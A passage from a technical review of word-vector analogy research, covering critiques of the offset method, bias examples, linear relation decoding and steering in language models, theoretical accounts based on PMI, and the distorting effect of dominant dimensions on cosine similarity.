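Two years earlier, Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had worked out what the formula rewards. If all the word vectors have length 1, picking the x with the largest cos(x, b − a + a*) is the same as picking the x with the largest

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

because the length of b − a + a* is the same for every candidate. So the method looks for a word that is similar to b and a* and unlike a. No offset appears in this version, and one large similarity can outweigh the other two.

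They gave the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" These are the similarities in their explicit vectors, which have one entry for each possible neighbouring word, based on how much more often than chance the two occur together:

| Similarity to | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| England (added) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| London (subtracted) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Baghdad (added) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
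| Total | 0.244 | 0.217 |

Iraq is more like England than Mosul is, since both are countries. But those numbers are tiny, and Mosul wins because it is so similar to Baghdad. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied and divided instead:

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The score now depends on ratios instead of absolute differences, and Iraq wins by 0.259 to 0.236. On Mikolov's questions, the multiplicative version raised the score of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%, and that of the explicit vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%. (Linzen later found a gain of only three points for his skip-gram vectors.) Since simple counts of neighbouring words did as well as a trained network, Levy and Goldberg concluded that training preserves patterns already present in the counts and does not discover new ones.

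They also tried a rule closer to the claim people usually draw from analogies. It picks the word whose offset from b points most nearly in the same direction as a* − a, regardless of the word's distance from b. This rule got 14.5% on Mikolov's questions. Given man, woman and king, it is likely to find something feminine that isn't royal. It did better than the standard method, 45% to 38%, on a test that supplied pairs of related words and required only ranking them. So the direction did carry information about the relation, but finding a word in a full vocabulary depended on closeness.

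### Harder relations

Mikolov's test covers 14 fairly easy relations. In 2016, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka built a broader one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Ten relations are inflections (student, students), ten derive one word from another (mad, madness), ten concern meaning, such as synonyms and opposites, and ten require knowledge of the world, such as which sound a dog makes. GloVe vectors scored 75% on Mikolov's questions but below 30% on BATS.

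Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used BATS to find out when the method succeeds. GloVe got 59.5% of the inflections right, 26.3% of the world knowledge, 10.2% of the questions about meaning and 8.2% of the derived words. Allowing the question words as answers cut the overall score from 26.1% to 6.0%. The best guide to success was how similar b was to the right answer:

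| Cosine between b and the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| under 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% |

Words can be related in thousands of ways, so no space can keep every word close to all its related words. Rogers and colleagues argued that the score measures how far a space happens to favour the relations that a test's creators picked.

Offsets also varied between word pairs with the same relation. The team tested "marry is to what?" ten times, each time with a different example of the prefix "re-", and the expected answer was always "remarry". The example "apply is to reapply" gave "remarry", but "tell is to retell" gave "betrothed", "acquire is to reacquire" gave "fiancée", and the other seven gave "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the answers differed because the example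 pairs had different offsets.

The vectors contain more of the information than the offset recovers. Rogers's team also tested a method, proposed by Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka in 2016, that trains a classifier to recognise the class of the answer (female words, say) and then looks for a member of that class near b. It scored 44.3% on BATS, and 44.7% with the question words allowed as answers. Like the offset, it did poorly on distant pairs, but it found a good deal that the offset had missed.

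### Real but weak regularity

The critics had shown that the test was bad, which left open whether the original claim was false. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar separated the two questions in *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020). Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for b* − b, where b* is the right answer. Leaving aside the vectors' lengths, the score of the right answer is

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · b + o_a · o_b

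The first term is the similarity between the two words in the pair, such as France and Paris. The second doesn't depend on the answer. Only the third compares the two offsets, as the test is meant to do. In word2vec, the third term was consistently positive but almost always smaller than the first.

The same algebra explains why the literal formula returns b. For vectors of length 1, the right answer beats b only if

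o_a · o_b > 1 − b · b*

If the two offsets are equally long, this is equivalent to a cosine above 0.5 between them, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. In word2vec the average cosine was 0.295 for inflections and lower for everything else. The offsets point in directions that differ too much. Rogers's team had suspected that they were too short to leave the neighbourhood of b, but Fournier and colleagues found them about as long as the word vectors themselves.

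A cosine of 0.295 could still reflect a real regularity, so they needed something to compare it with. They shuffled the pairs within each relation, matching France with Beijing and China with Paris, for example. Shuffled offsets can also be fairly parallel, simply because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets are more alike than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference. For word2vec they found:

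| Relations | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Word vectors encode some relations as offsets. The regularity is strong for grammar but barely above chance for facts such as which city is a country's capital, the kind that made the method famous. The standard test also ranks sets of vectors badly. Numberbatch, whose vectors draw on a database of general knowledge, scored below word2vec on all four types of relation in the standard test but above it on all four in pairing consistency.

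This matters for steering because the average offset between pairs equals the difference between the two groups' means, so shuffling the pairs doesn't change it. The difference of means reflects what separates the groups, which is enough for a vector meant to make text more polite. It isn't evidence of a relation that matches each member of the first group with its own partner in the second.

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) lists four papers from 2014 to 2020 showing that the standard measure mixes several properties together, so by then anyone who looked for the problem could find it quickly.

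### Man is to doctor

The exclusion rule did the most damage outside the benchmarks, in the study of bias. "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became a standard example of prejudice in word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues gave human raters that pairing as an example of a stereotype. But the standard rule excludes words that appear in the question, so a program that follows it can't answer "doctor".

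Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the rule from the software and asked again, using Google's word2vec vectors:

| Question | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The multiplicative variant gave the same answers. Bolukbasi's team had also designed a different search, for pairs of words whose offset is parallel to the one between "man" and "woman". Its results depend on two settings, a maximum distance and the number of words considered. Nissim and colleagues could get "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist" by changing these settings. The original search covered only the 50,000 most frequent words, so it could not return "gynecologist", which is number 51,839.

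People's expectations distorted the results further. One research team accidentally reversed its question and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the bias it was looking for. In a corrected version, five of the six example answers would have come below one of the question words in the vectors' ranking.

However, getting "doctor" without the rule doesn't show that the vectors are fair. The literal formula returned a word from the question in 98% of Linzen's cases, and when Nissim's team lifted the rule, the standard score on Mikolov's questions fell from 0.74 to 0.21. Without the rule, even the famous sum can come out as "man is to king as woman is to king". Neither answer is much evidence about bias. Nissim's team accepted that word vectors contain bias, and pointed to other measurements that detect it without analogies.

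### The same arithmetic inside language models

The capital-city vector that Turner's team credited to Merullo is a stronger kind of evidence than an analogy score, because the model itself has to produce the answer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick converted GPT-2 Medium's activations into word predictions at every layer. When the model answered a question about the capital of Poland, its top prediction was "Poland" in the middle layers, then switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19. They saved the vector that the feed-forward network added at that layer.

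To test it, they gave the model nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated so that it would predict "China" next. They then replaced the output of the last several feed-forward networks with the saved vector. The right capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. Similar vectors worked in 53.5% of cases for capital letters and 7.8% for the past tense. In GPT-J, a larger model, the effect was weaker for capitals and tenses.

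This test is stricter than the 2013 ones, which makes its percentages look low by comparison. The question word competes with every other word, and in the typical failure it still ranked first, as b does in the literal formula. Merullo and colleagues also recorded what the model did without the vector, a baseline like Linzen's "only b". The capital already ranked roughly tenth, and the vector moved it to about third, so closeness accounts for part of the result here too. For capital letters, they also tried the opposite direction, a kind of check that Linzen's plurals had failed. With the top third of the feed-forward networks removed, adding the vector raised accuracy from 4.5% to 29.5%, and subtracting it cut accuracy to zero.

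One older finding carried over here. Merullo's team cites Gladkova's result that offsets fail for relations that aren't one-to-one, such as country and language, but doesn't cite Linzen. The team tried three such relations and found no sign of the mechanism in any of them.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, allowed the model a more flexible operation. Let s be the activation for a subject such as Miles Davis in a middle layer, and o the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximated the step between them as

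o ≈ W s + b

where b is now an offset and W is a matrix, which can stretch or flatten the space before b shifts it. An offset alone moves every musician by the same amount and so preserves all the differences between them. A matrix can erase those differences, so that many musicians end up at "trumpet". They calculated W and b from the model's own response to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples.

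In GPT-J, this map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. For companies and their chief executives, it never got above 6%, although GPT-J answered 69 of them correctly. Using the average offset without the matrix did worse, as did reading the answer directly from s. Edits made by inverting the map changed the model's answer, so the map described something the model uses.

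The two simpler methods are almost exactly the comparisons an analogy critic would ask for. Hernandez and colleagues cite the literature on controls for probes, but they credit the offset baseline to Mikolov and Merullo and cite none of the analogy critics, so they rediscovered the control. Belinkov and Andreas, two of the co-authors, complained that year about others overlooking earlier work.

Later work has moved further from pure offsets. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), multiplying by a matrix alone did nearly as well as the full formula for grammatical relations. A failure like the one on chief executives may also reflect the method more than the model. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and found linear structure in output embeddings where Hernandez's team had reported none. The classifier's advantage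 over offsets on BATS had likewise shown that results depend on the method. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) adds that this line of work still relies on labelled pairs or relations, so the choice of relations still affects the results.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) repeat the 2013 experiment most closely in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They ran Mikolov's words through Llama-2-7b, preceded by a phrase such as "She travelled to", and did arithmetic on the activations. For capitals, the raw activations gave the right answer 47% of the time. They suspected interference from other information in the activations, such as each word's spelling.

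Feucht and colleagues filtered the activations using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) had identified some heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact form. Feucht and colleagues added up the weight matrices of the 80 strongest meaning heads and multiplied each activation by the sum. Accuracy on capitals rose to 80%, about what the model achieves when prompted with five examples. For pairs like "code" and "coding", the heads that copy form raised accuracy from around 30% to around 80%, according to the project page. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions did not lower accuracy, so a small subspace is enough.

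The comparison behind the gain over raw activations is fair, since both methods chose from the same candidates. The 80% isn't comparable with earlier scores, because the answer only had to be the nearest of the words in that task. Mikolov's list of common capitals has 23 pairs, which leaves 46 words to choose from instead of a whole vocabulary. The team did allow the question words as answers, and noted that wrong answers in tasks such as verb forms were often one of them, but didn't link this to Linzen's finding from nine years earlier. The paper's seven references include Mikolov's work but nothing by his critics.

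This limit was already known, but the experiments don't account for it. They compare the selected heads with chance, with all the heads together and with prompting, but not with the nearest neighbour of b or with shuffled pairs. Multiplying by the matrix might make the offsets more parallel, or it might only bring "China" and "Beijing" closer together, and either would raise the score. Running the "only b" baseline before and after the multiplication would help to tell which happened.

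## Mathematical explanations of why directions appear

Skip-gram is not trained to solve analogies, yet the offsets between some pairs of its word vectors end up roughly parallel. Since 2014, researchers have tried to derive this from how words occur together in text. The newest theories also predict shapes found in the internal representations of large language models.

### Word vectors as a compressed table

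Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words picked from the text is w and c, and p(w) and p(c) are the probabilities of each word separately. If "king" and "throne" are neighbours 40 times in a text where chance would give 2, their PMI is log 20, or about 3. PMI is zero for words that are neighbours as often as chance predicts, and negative for words that are neighbours less often.

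Skip-gram with negative sampling approximates these values, as Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). Their argument takes one pair of words at a time. During training, the program meets "king" and "throne" as a real pair 40 times. If it draws k = 5 random words for each real neighbour, it also meets them as a fake pair about 5 × 2 = 10 times. It gives the pair the score x = v_w · v′_c, and this pair's share of the training objective is

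40 log σ(x) + 10 log σ(−x)

The sum is largest when eˣ = 40/10, so the best score is log 4. In general,

v_w · v′_c = log (real count / fake count) = PMI(w, c) − log k

Word2vec's two sets of vectors factorise a table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour, and PMI − log k in each cell. Multiplying the two sets together gives the table back. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments, the table had 189,533 rows and as many columns, while each word's vector had at most 1,000 numbers.

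The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every cell. With fewer dimensions, skip-gram fits frequent pairs at the expense of rare ones. With k = 5, its objective was 39% away from its best possible value at 100 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. A closer fit doesn't guarantee better analogies. A table that kept only the positive cells almost reached the optimum but got 46.6% of the grammatical analogies right, compared with 61.9% for skip-gram.

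*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* also compares the trained word2vec vectors of 10,000 frequent words with the vectors that a purely linear compression of the PMI table would give. The correlations mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.8, so the two sets of vectors only partly match.

### From equal ratios to equal offsets

Suppose that for every neighbouring word c

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

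Pennington, Socher and Manning suggested this condition in 2014, when they introduced GloVe. Both ratios should be near 1 for a neutral word like "food", well above 1 for "he", and below 1 for "dress".

The logarithm of the left side equals PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c), because p(c) cancels. Each PMI is a dot product plus log k, which also cancels, so

(v_king − v_queen) · v′_c = (v_man − v_woman) · v′_c for every c

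If king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with every context vector, and the context vectors span the space, then the two differences are equal. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) prove this in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* for vectors that exactly fit the table of word-context co-occurrence statistics.

However, real vectors don't fit the table exactly, and the proof doesn't explain why the ratios should be equal.

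Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, worked on the first gap. They modelled a text as a slow random walk through topics. The current topic is a vector, the probability of each word w is proportional to exp(topic · v_w), and neighbouring words have almost the same topic. They also assumed isotropy, meaning that the word vectors spread out evenly in all directions. With d dimensions and a constant Z, they derived

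log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting the first expression for each of the two words from the second gives PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's result, this holds for low-dimensional vectors.

When Arora and colleagues trained vectors so that their dot products fit PMI, the average error was still 17%. The analogy formula combines six such dot products, and the right answer typically beats the runner-up by less than the error. They argue that analogies work anyway because every context word supplies one equation for the offset. A vocabulary of 68,430 words gives 68,430 equations for perhaps 300 unknown numbers. Solving them together averages out most of the noise and shrinks the relative error by a factor of about √(300/68,430), to roughly a fifteenth, provided that the errors are unrelated to the main directions of the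 vectors.

Critics have concentrated on isotropy. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite 2017 measurements by Mimno and Thompson showing that skip-gram vectors don't spread evenly. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) adds that perfect evenness would make all directions in the PMI table equally strong, while in real text their strengths vary widely. But the averaging argument only requires that the weakest direction not be too much weaker than the typical one, and in Arora's vectors and skip-gram's it was about a third as strong. The objection therefore weakens the random-walk account more than it weakens the explanation of why noise averages out.

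### Why should the ratios be equal?

Arora's team took the equal ratios as given. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, tried to derive the analogy from the meanings of the words. On their definition, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words around "king" have the same distribution as the words around "man" and "royal" when those two occur together. An analogy is then a paraphrase between two pairs. Man is to king as woman is to queen if, for every c,

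p(c | man and queen nearby) ≈ p(c | woman and king nearby)

"Analogies Explained: Towards Understanding Word Embeddings" proves that the PMI row for "queen" equals the row for "king" minus the row for "man" plus the row for "woman", plus two kinds of error. The first is the difference between the words that tend to appear near "king" and "woman" together and those that tend to appear near "queen" and "man" together. The second comes from statistical dependence between the words within each pair.

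The equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, so it explains an analogy only if the errors are small. Allen and Hospedales also assume, without proving it for word2vec, that compressing the PMI rows into short vectors roughly preserves addition. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 are compatible with that assumption. A bigger problem is that the paraphrases this account needs don't hold in real text, according to *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*.

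Ethayarajh and colleagues left meaning aside and asked which word counts produce a parallelogram. Their measure is

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) p(y | x) ]

In their model, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises. If csPMI is the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman, the four words form a quadrilateral with equal opposite sides. Allen and Hospedales objected that this isn't enough in more than two dimensions. If you fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, the opposite sides stay equal but the shape is no longer flat. A revised version of the proof therefore requires the four points to lie in one plane. (Even then, two of the sides could cross.)

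The revised proof also assumes that the fit to the table is exact, that every word is equally likely to occur near itself, and that the context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors. The last assumption can't be exactly true. Allen and Hospedales had pointed out, in criticizing Arora's model, that typical PMI tables rule out identical word and context vectors, and the same reasoning rules out scaled copies.

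The account predicts that analogies work better for relations whose pairs have similar csPMI values. Across the 14 relations in Mikolov's test, accuracy tended to fall as the variance of csPMI rose (correlation −0.70). Accuracy was 95.4% for common capitals and 9.2% for currencies. Half of the country–currency pairs occurred together 19 times or fewer in Wikipedia, while the median for common capitals was over 3,400. Both the counts and the vectors are noisy for such rare pairs.

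### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain the equal ratios by describing each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute independently affects which words occur together. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common, and the rate at which two words occur together is the rate expected by chance multiplied by one factor for each attribute. That factor is 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute's influence.

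Take two attributes, royal and female, with s = 0.5 for both. Agreement multiplies the rate by 1.5 and disagreement by 0.5. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty but not on gender, so they meet 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| queen | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| man | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
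| woman | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Compare "king" with "queen" in any column. The factor for royalty is the same for both words, so it cancels. The ratio is 1.5/0.5 = 3 if the context word is male and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 if it is female, and its logarithm is plus or minus log 3. For "man" and "woman" the royalty factor cancels too, and the log ratios are the same. In logarithms, then, king − queen and man − woman are both

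(log 3, −log 3, log 3, −log 3)

The offsets match because gender has the same effect on a royal word as on a common one.

The table also compresses well. Write each attribute as +1 or −1, with r for royal and f for female. For any two words in the example,

PMI = log 0.75 + ½ log 3 × (r r′ + f f′)

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors with one coordinate per attribute. Since √(½ log 3) is about 0.74, "king" becomes (0.74, −0.74), "queen" (0.74, 0.74), "man" (−0.74, −0.74) and "woman" (−0.74, 0.74). These points are the corners of a square. Three attributes would give a cube, like the one on which Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed their kinship terms in 1973. Korchinski and colleagues cite them for this picture, so the older model carried over here. Eight attributes define 256 words, but eight dimensions plus one for the constant are enough to represent them.

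The offsets match only if we take logarithms. With the raw numbers in the table, king − queen is (1.5, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5) and man − woman is (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −1.5). Korchinski and colleagues also found that, among vectors they computed from Wikipedia, those based on logarithms did better on Mikolov's analogies than those based on raw ratios. The scores of the logarithm-based vectors levelled off as the team added dimensions.

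The model also explains how vectors can encode the relation between two words that never occur together in the training text. In 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from a corpus the text in which the two words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", occurred together, and the analogies still worked.

In a larger vocabulary, most of the evidence about gender comes from words outside the pair. "King" still occurs near "he" and "queen" near "she". With eight attributes, the table has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells. Emptying the cell for every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 of them, so the table's main directions hardly move. In the four-word example, the same deletion would empty a quarter of the table, and the offsets would stop matching. Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on Wikipedia, where setting the cells for the paired words to zero lowered accuracy only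 slightly. In their simulations, analogies also survived removing 85% of the words.

The explanation depends on attributes being independent, but real attributes interact, and an ambiguous word like "bank" has several lists of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge the problem of ambiguity and also leave out categories nested within other categories. In the noise-free model, all the offsets for an attribute are identical, but measured offsets are only roughly parallel.

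### Why the months form a circle

Language models represent some properties with more than two values as circles. Engels and colleagues found one for the days of the week, and the months of the year form another. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such circles from word counts. It assumes that how often two months occur together relative to chance, measured by PMI, depends only on the time between them. March and April then have the same PMI as September and October, or December and January.

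Seasons make a smaller example. Suppose that a season's PMI is 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. These four vectors have exactly those dot products:

- spring (1, 0)
- summer (0, 1)
- autumn (−1, 0)
- winter (0, −1)

The vectors for the months lie on a circle, in calendar order. A table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) between months breaks down into waves if its entries depend only on the time between the months. The slowest wave takes one year and needs two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, which together trace the circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found that the PMI of months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case, the squared size of the nth wave is proportional to 1 / (1 + σ²π²n²), where σ describes how slowly the PMI falls, so the slow waves are the largest.

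The circle limits what steering with a single vector can do. The step from spring to summer is (−1, 1), while the step from autumn to winter is the opposite, (1, −1). All four steps to the next season average to zero, so a difference of means for "one season later" would be zero, even though these vectors represent the order of the seasons perfectly. Moving forward by a season requires rotating the vector rather than adding a fixed one to it.

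The same theory predicts that historical years lie along an open curve, because they don't repeat, and that places form something like a map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models.

They also repeated the deletion experiment. After they blanked out every cell for a pair of months in a table of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which served as a control, were not. (The plot of the circle leaves out "May", which has other meanings.)

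### From word counts to language models

A language model learns from whole passages, not a table of word pairs. But its last step has the same form as skip-gram. If h is the final activation and u_y is the output vector for the token y, the probability of y is proportional to exp(h · u_y), so

log [ p(queen | text) / p(king | text) ] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

Jiang and colleagues used this form in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). In their model, hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the text so far and the next token. Training pushes the language model's log odds towards the true ones. If changing one concept shifts those log odds by the same amount whatever the other concepts are, the corresponding differences between vectors point in the same direction, much as in the table of kings and queens.

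When the text leaves no doubt about the next token, the true log odds are infinite. The model can then keep improving by making its vectors longer, and the data no longer determine a single best solution. In this case, Jiang and colleagues rely on a known tendency of gradient descent, the standard training method, to settle on particular directions among the many that would work. They show that this tendency favours parallel differences. Their proof assumes the vectors can take any value, so it doesn't explain how the layers of a transformer come to compute them.

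In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked what it means for such a model to have a direction for a concept. They start from counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". If u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and all the other differences point in the same direction g, then the dot product h · g tracks the log odds of a female word over a male one, so g works as a probe for the concept.

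A good steering vector should change the odds for gender without changing the odds for concepts that can vary separately, such as whether the next word is English or French. Suppose that the direction for female is (1, 0) and the one for French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to h raises the log odds of a female word by 1, but it also raises those of a French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) still raises the log odds of a female word by 1 but doesn't change those of a French word. So the best probe and the best steering vector are different. The unwanted change in the odds of French can occur even with perfectly balanced examples, so White's remedy for his smile vector wouldn't prevent it.

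Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which separately variable concepts are at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how the vectors' entries vary together across the vocabulary:

steering vector = (covariance matrix)⁻¹ × g

If the two concepts in the example are independent and have equal variance, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying this inverse by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), as required.

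The estimate assumes that separate concepts are independent across the vocabulary when rare and common tokens are weighted equally. The theory also covers only the final activation, while most steering takes place in the middle layers. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a difference of means computed in those layers is the right vector for both measuring a concept and steering with it.

### A direction in the text or in the computation?

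If word counts alone can produce a direction, finding it in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it. A recent dispute about categories shows how easy it is to confuse a direction's presence with its use.

In later work, Park and other colleagues found that the vector for a narrow category, such as bird, is roughly the vector for the broader category, animal, plus a step at right angles to it. They reasoned that changing a representation from bird to fish should not change how strongly it represents animal, and steps at right angles to the animal vector make this possible.

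Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reproduced the pattern without a language model. They assumed only that the rate at which two words occur together falls exponentially with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by category. Vectors computed from this rule had nearly the same right angles as the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. When Nava and Wyart matched categories with the wrong parents, the pattern shifted clearly in both sets of vectors. The right angles are real, but they are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

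By the same reasoning, an easy control for claims about geometry is to look for the same shape in word2vec vectors trained on similar text. If the shape is there, the text is enough to explain it. Some findings would go beyond this baseline. For example, Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. Word2vec can't reproduce this change because it has only one vector for "May", whatever the context.

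But the model may also compute with a structure that comes from the text. Training rewards a model for using whatever helps it predict, and a circle of months is convenient for working out which month comes five months after November. Karkada and colleagues make this point themselves, and cite studies in which models use parallelograms to complete relations and circles to add. Nava and Wyart agree that such an arrangement may be useful to the model, but deny that it arises because it is useful.

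The control can't show whether a model uses a shape, because a model could have exactly the same circle whether or not it calculates with it. Engels and colleagues tested this directly in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They altered the activations within the plane of the circle, and the answers changed accordingly. This is evidence that the models use the circle for these calculations, wherever it came from. Nava and Wyart's comparison includes no such intervention, so it doesn't show whether Gemma uses the right angles between its categories.

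## How word frequency and dominant dimensions distort similarity

Claims about parallel offsets, right angles and neighbouring words all rest on the cosine, which is easy to misread when every vector in a space contains the same large component. Suppose that the average vector of a vocabulary is (10, 0, 0), and that three of its words are:

- banana (10, 1, 0)
- plum (10, 1, 0.2)
- treaty (10, 0, 1)

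The cosine between "banana" and "treaty" is 0.99, which makes them look almost identical. Subtracting the average from both vectors leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. The same subtraction lowers the cosine between "banana" and "plum" only from 0.9998 to 0.98. The raw cosines rank the two pairs correctly, but here even unrelated words have a raw cosine of 0.99.

Subtracting one word vector from another also removes the component that all the vectors share, so plum − banana is the same before and after centring. Offsets and differences of means therefore avoid the simplest form of this distortion.

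### A narrow cone of words

Mimno and Thompson (2017) showed in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* that skip-gram produces vectors with a shared component. They trained vectors on Wikipedia articles and compared those of 400 words, from very common to rare, with the average vector. All 400 pointed towards the average, whereas about half would have pointed away from it if the vectors had been spread out evenly.

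Negative sampling gives the word vectors a shared component. Early in training, all dot products are near zero, so the model gives every pair of words a probability of about one half. It then pulls a word towards the context vector of one real neighbour and pushes it away from those of k random words, each with about the same force. With k = 5, the pushes outweigh the pull, and the word vectors and context vectors drift to opposite sides of the space. The shared component grew when Mimno and Thompson raised k from 1 to 15, so it reflects a training setting rather than meaning.

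Word frequency had little effect on how far skip-gram vectors pointed along the average vector. It had a clear effect in GloVe, where rare words pointed the opposite way from common ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this paper as showing that frequency heavily influences word vectors, which fits its GloVe results better than its skip-gram results.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the word vectors in every set they tested shared a common vector. Its length was between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. After they subtracted it, much of the remaining variation lay along about 10 directions in the 300-dimensional space. A word's position along the first two depended strongly on its frequency. Two equally common words have similar coordinates along these two directions, which raises their cosine similarity regardless of their meanings.

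Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average vector and then deleted the few directions of greatest variation, about one for every hundred dimensions. The usual practice is to keep those directions and discard the weakest. On seven tests that compare cosines with human ratings of word similarity, word2vec improved every time, by about one point out of 100 on average. GloVe gained 2.4 points on average but lost 2.6 on one of the tests. Analogy scores rose by only 0.4 points, which Mu and Viswanath attribute to the subtraction in the analogy formula already cancelling part of what they removed.

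Removing the average alone helped less in Mimno and Thompson's experiments. The score fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one similarity test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. These tests score only the order of the word pairs, and a component that all words share can bring the cosines closer together without changing their order much, as in the example of the banana, the plum and the treaty. The distortion matters more when someone interprets the value of the cosine itself.

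### One dimension out of 768

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) cites both papers and examines three contextual language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

Ethayarajh proposed measuring this baseline in each layer and subtracting it. Suppose that the activations of random words have an average cosine of 0.99, and that one word's activations in different sentences average 0.95. The word's activations are then less alike than those of random words, although 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly changes them.

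Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the source of these high baselines. The cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they could calculate how much dimension i contributes to the similarity of u and v:

contribution of i = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

They averaged this over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. The transformers have 768 dimensions and the word vectors 300.

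| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |

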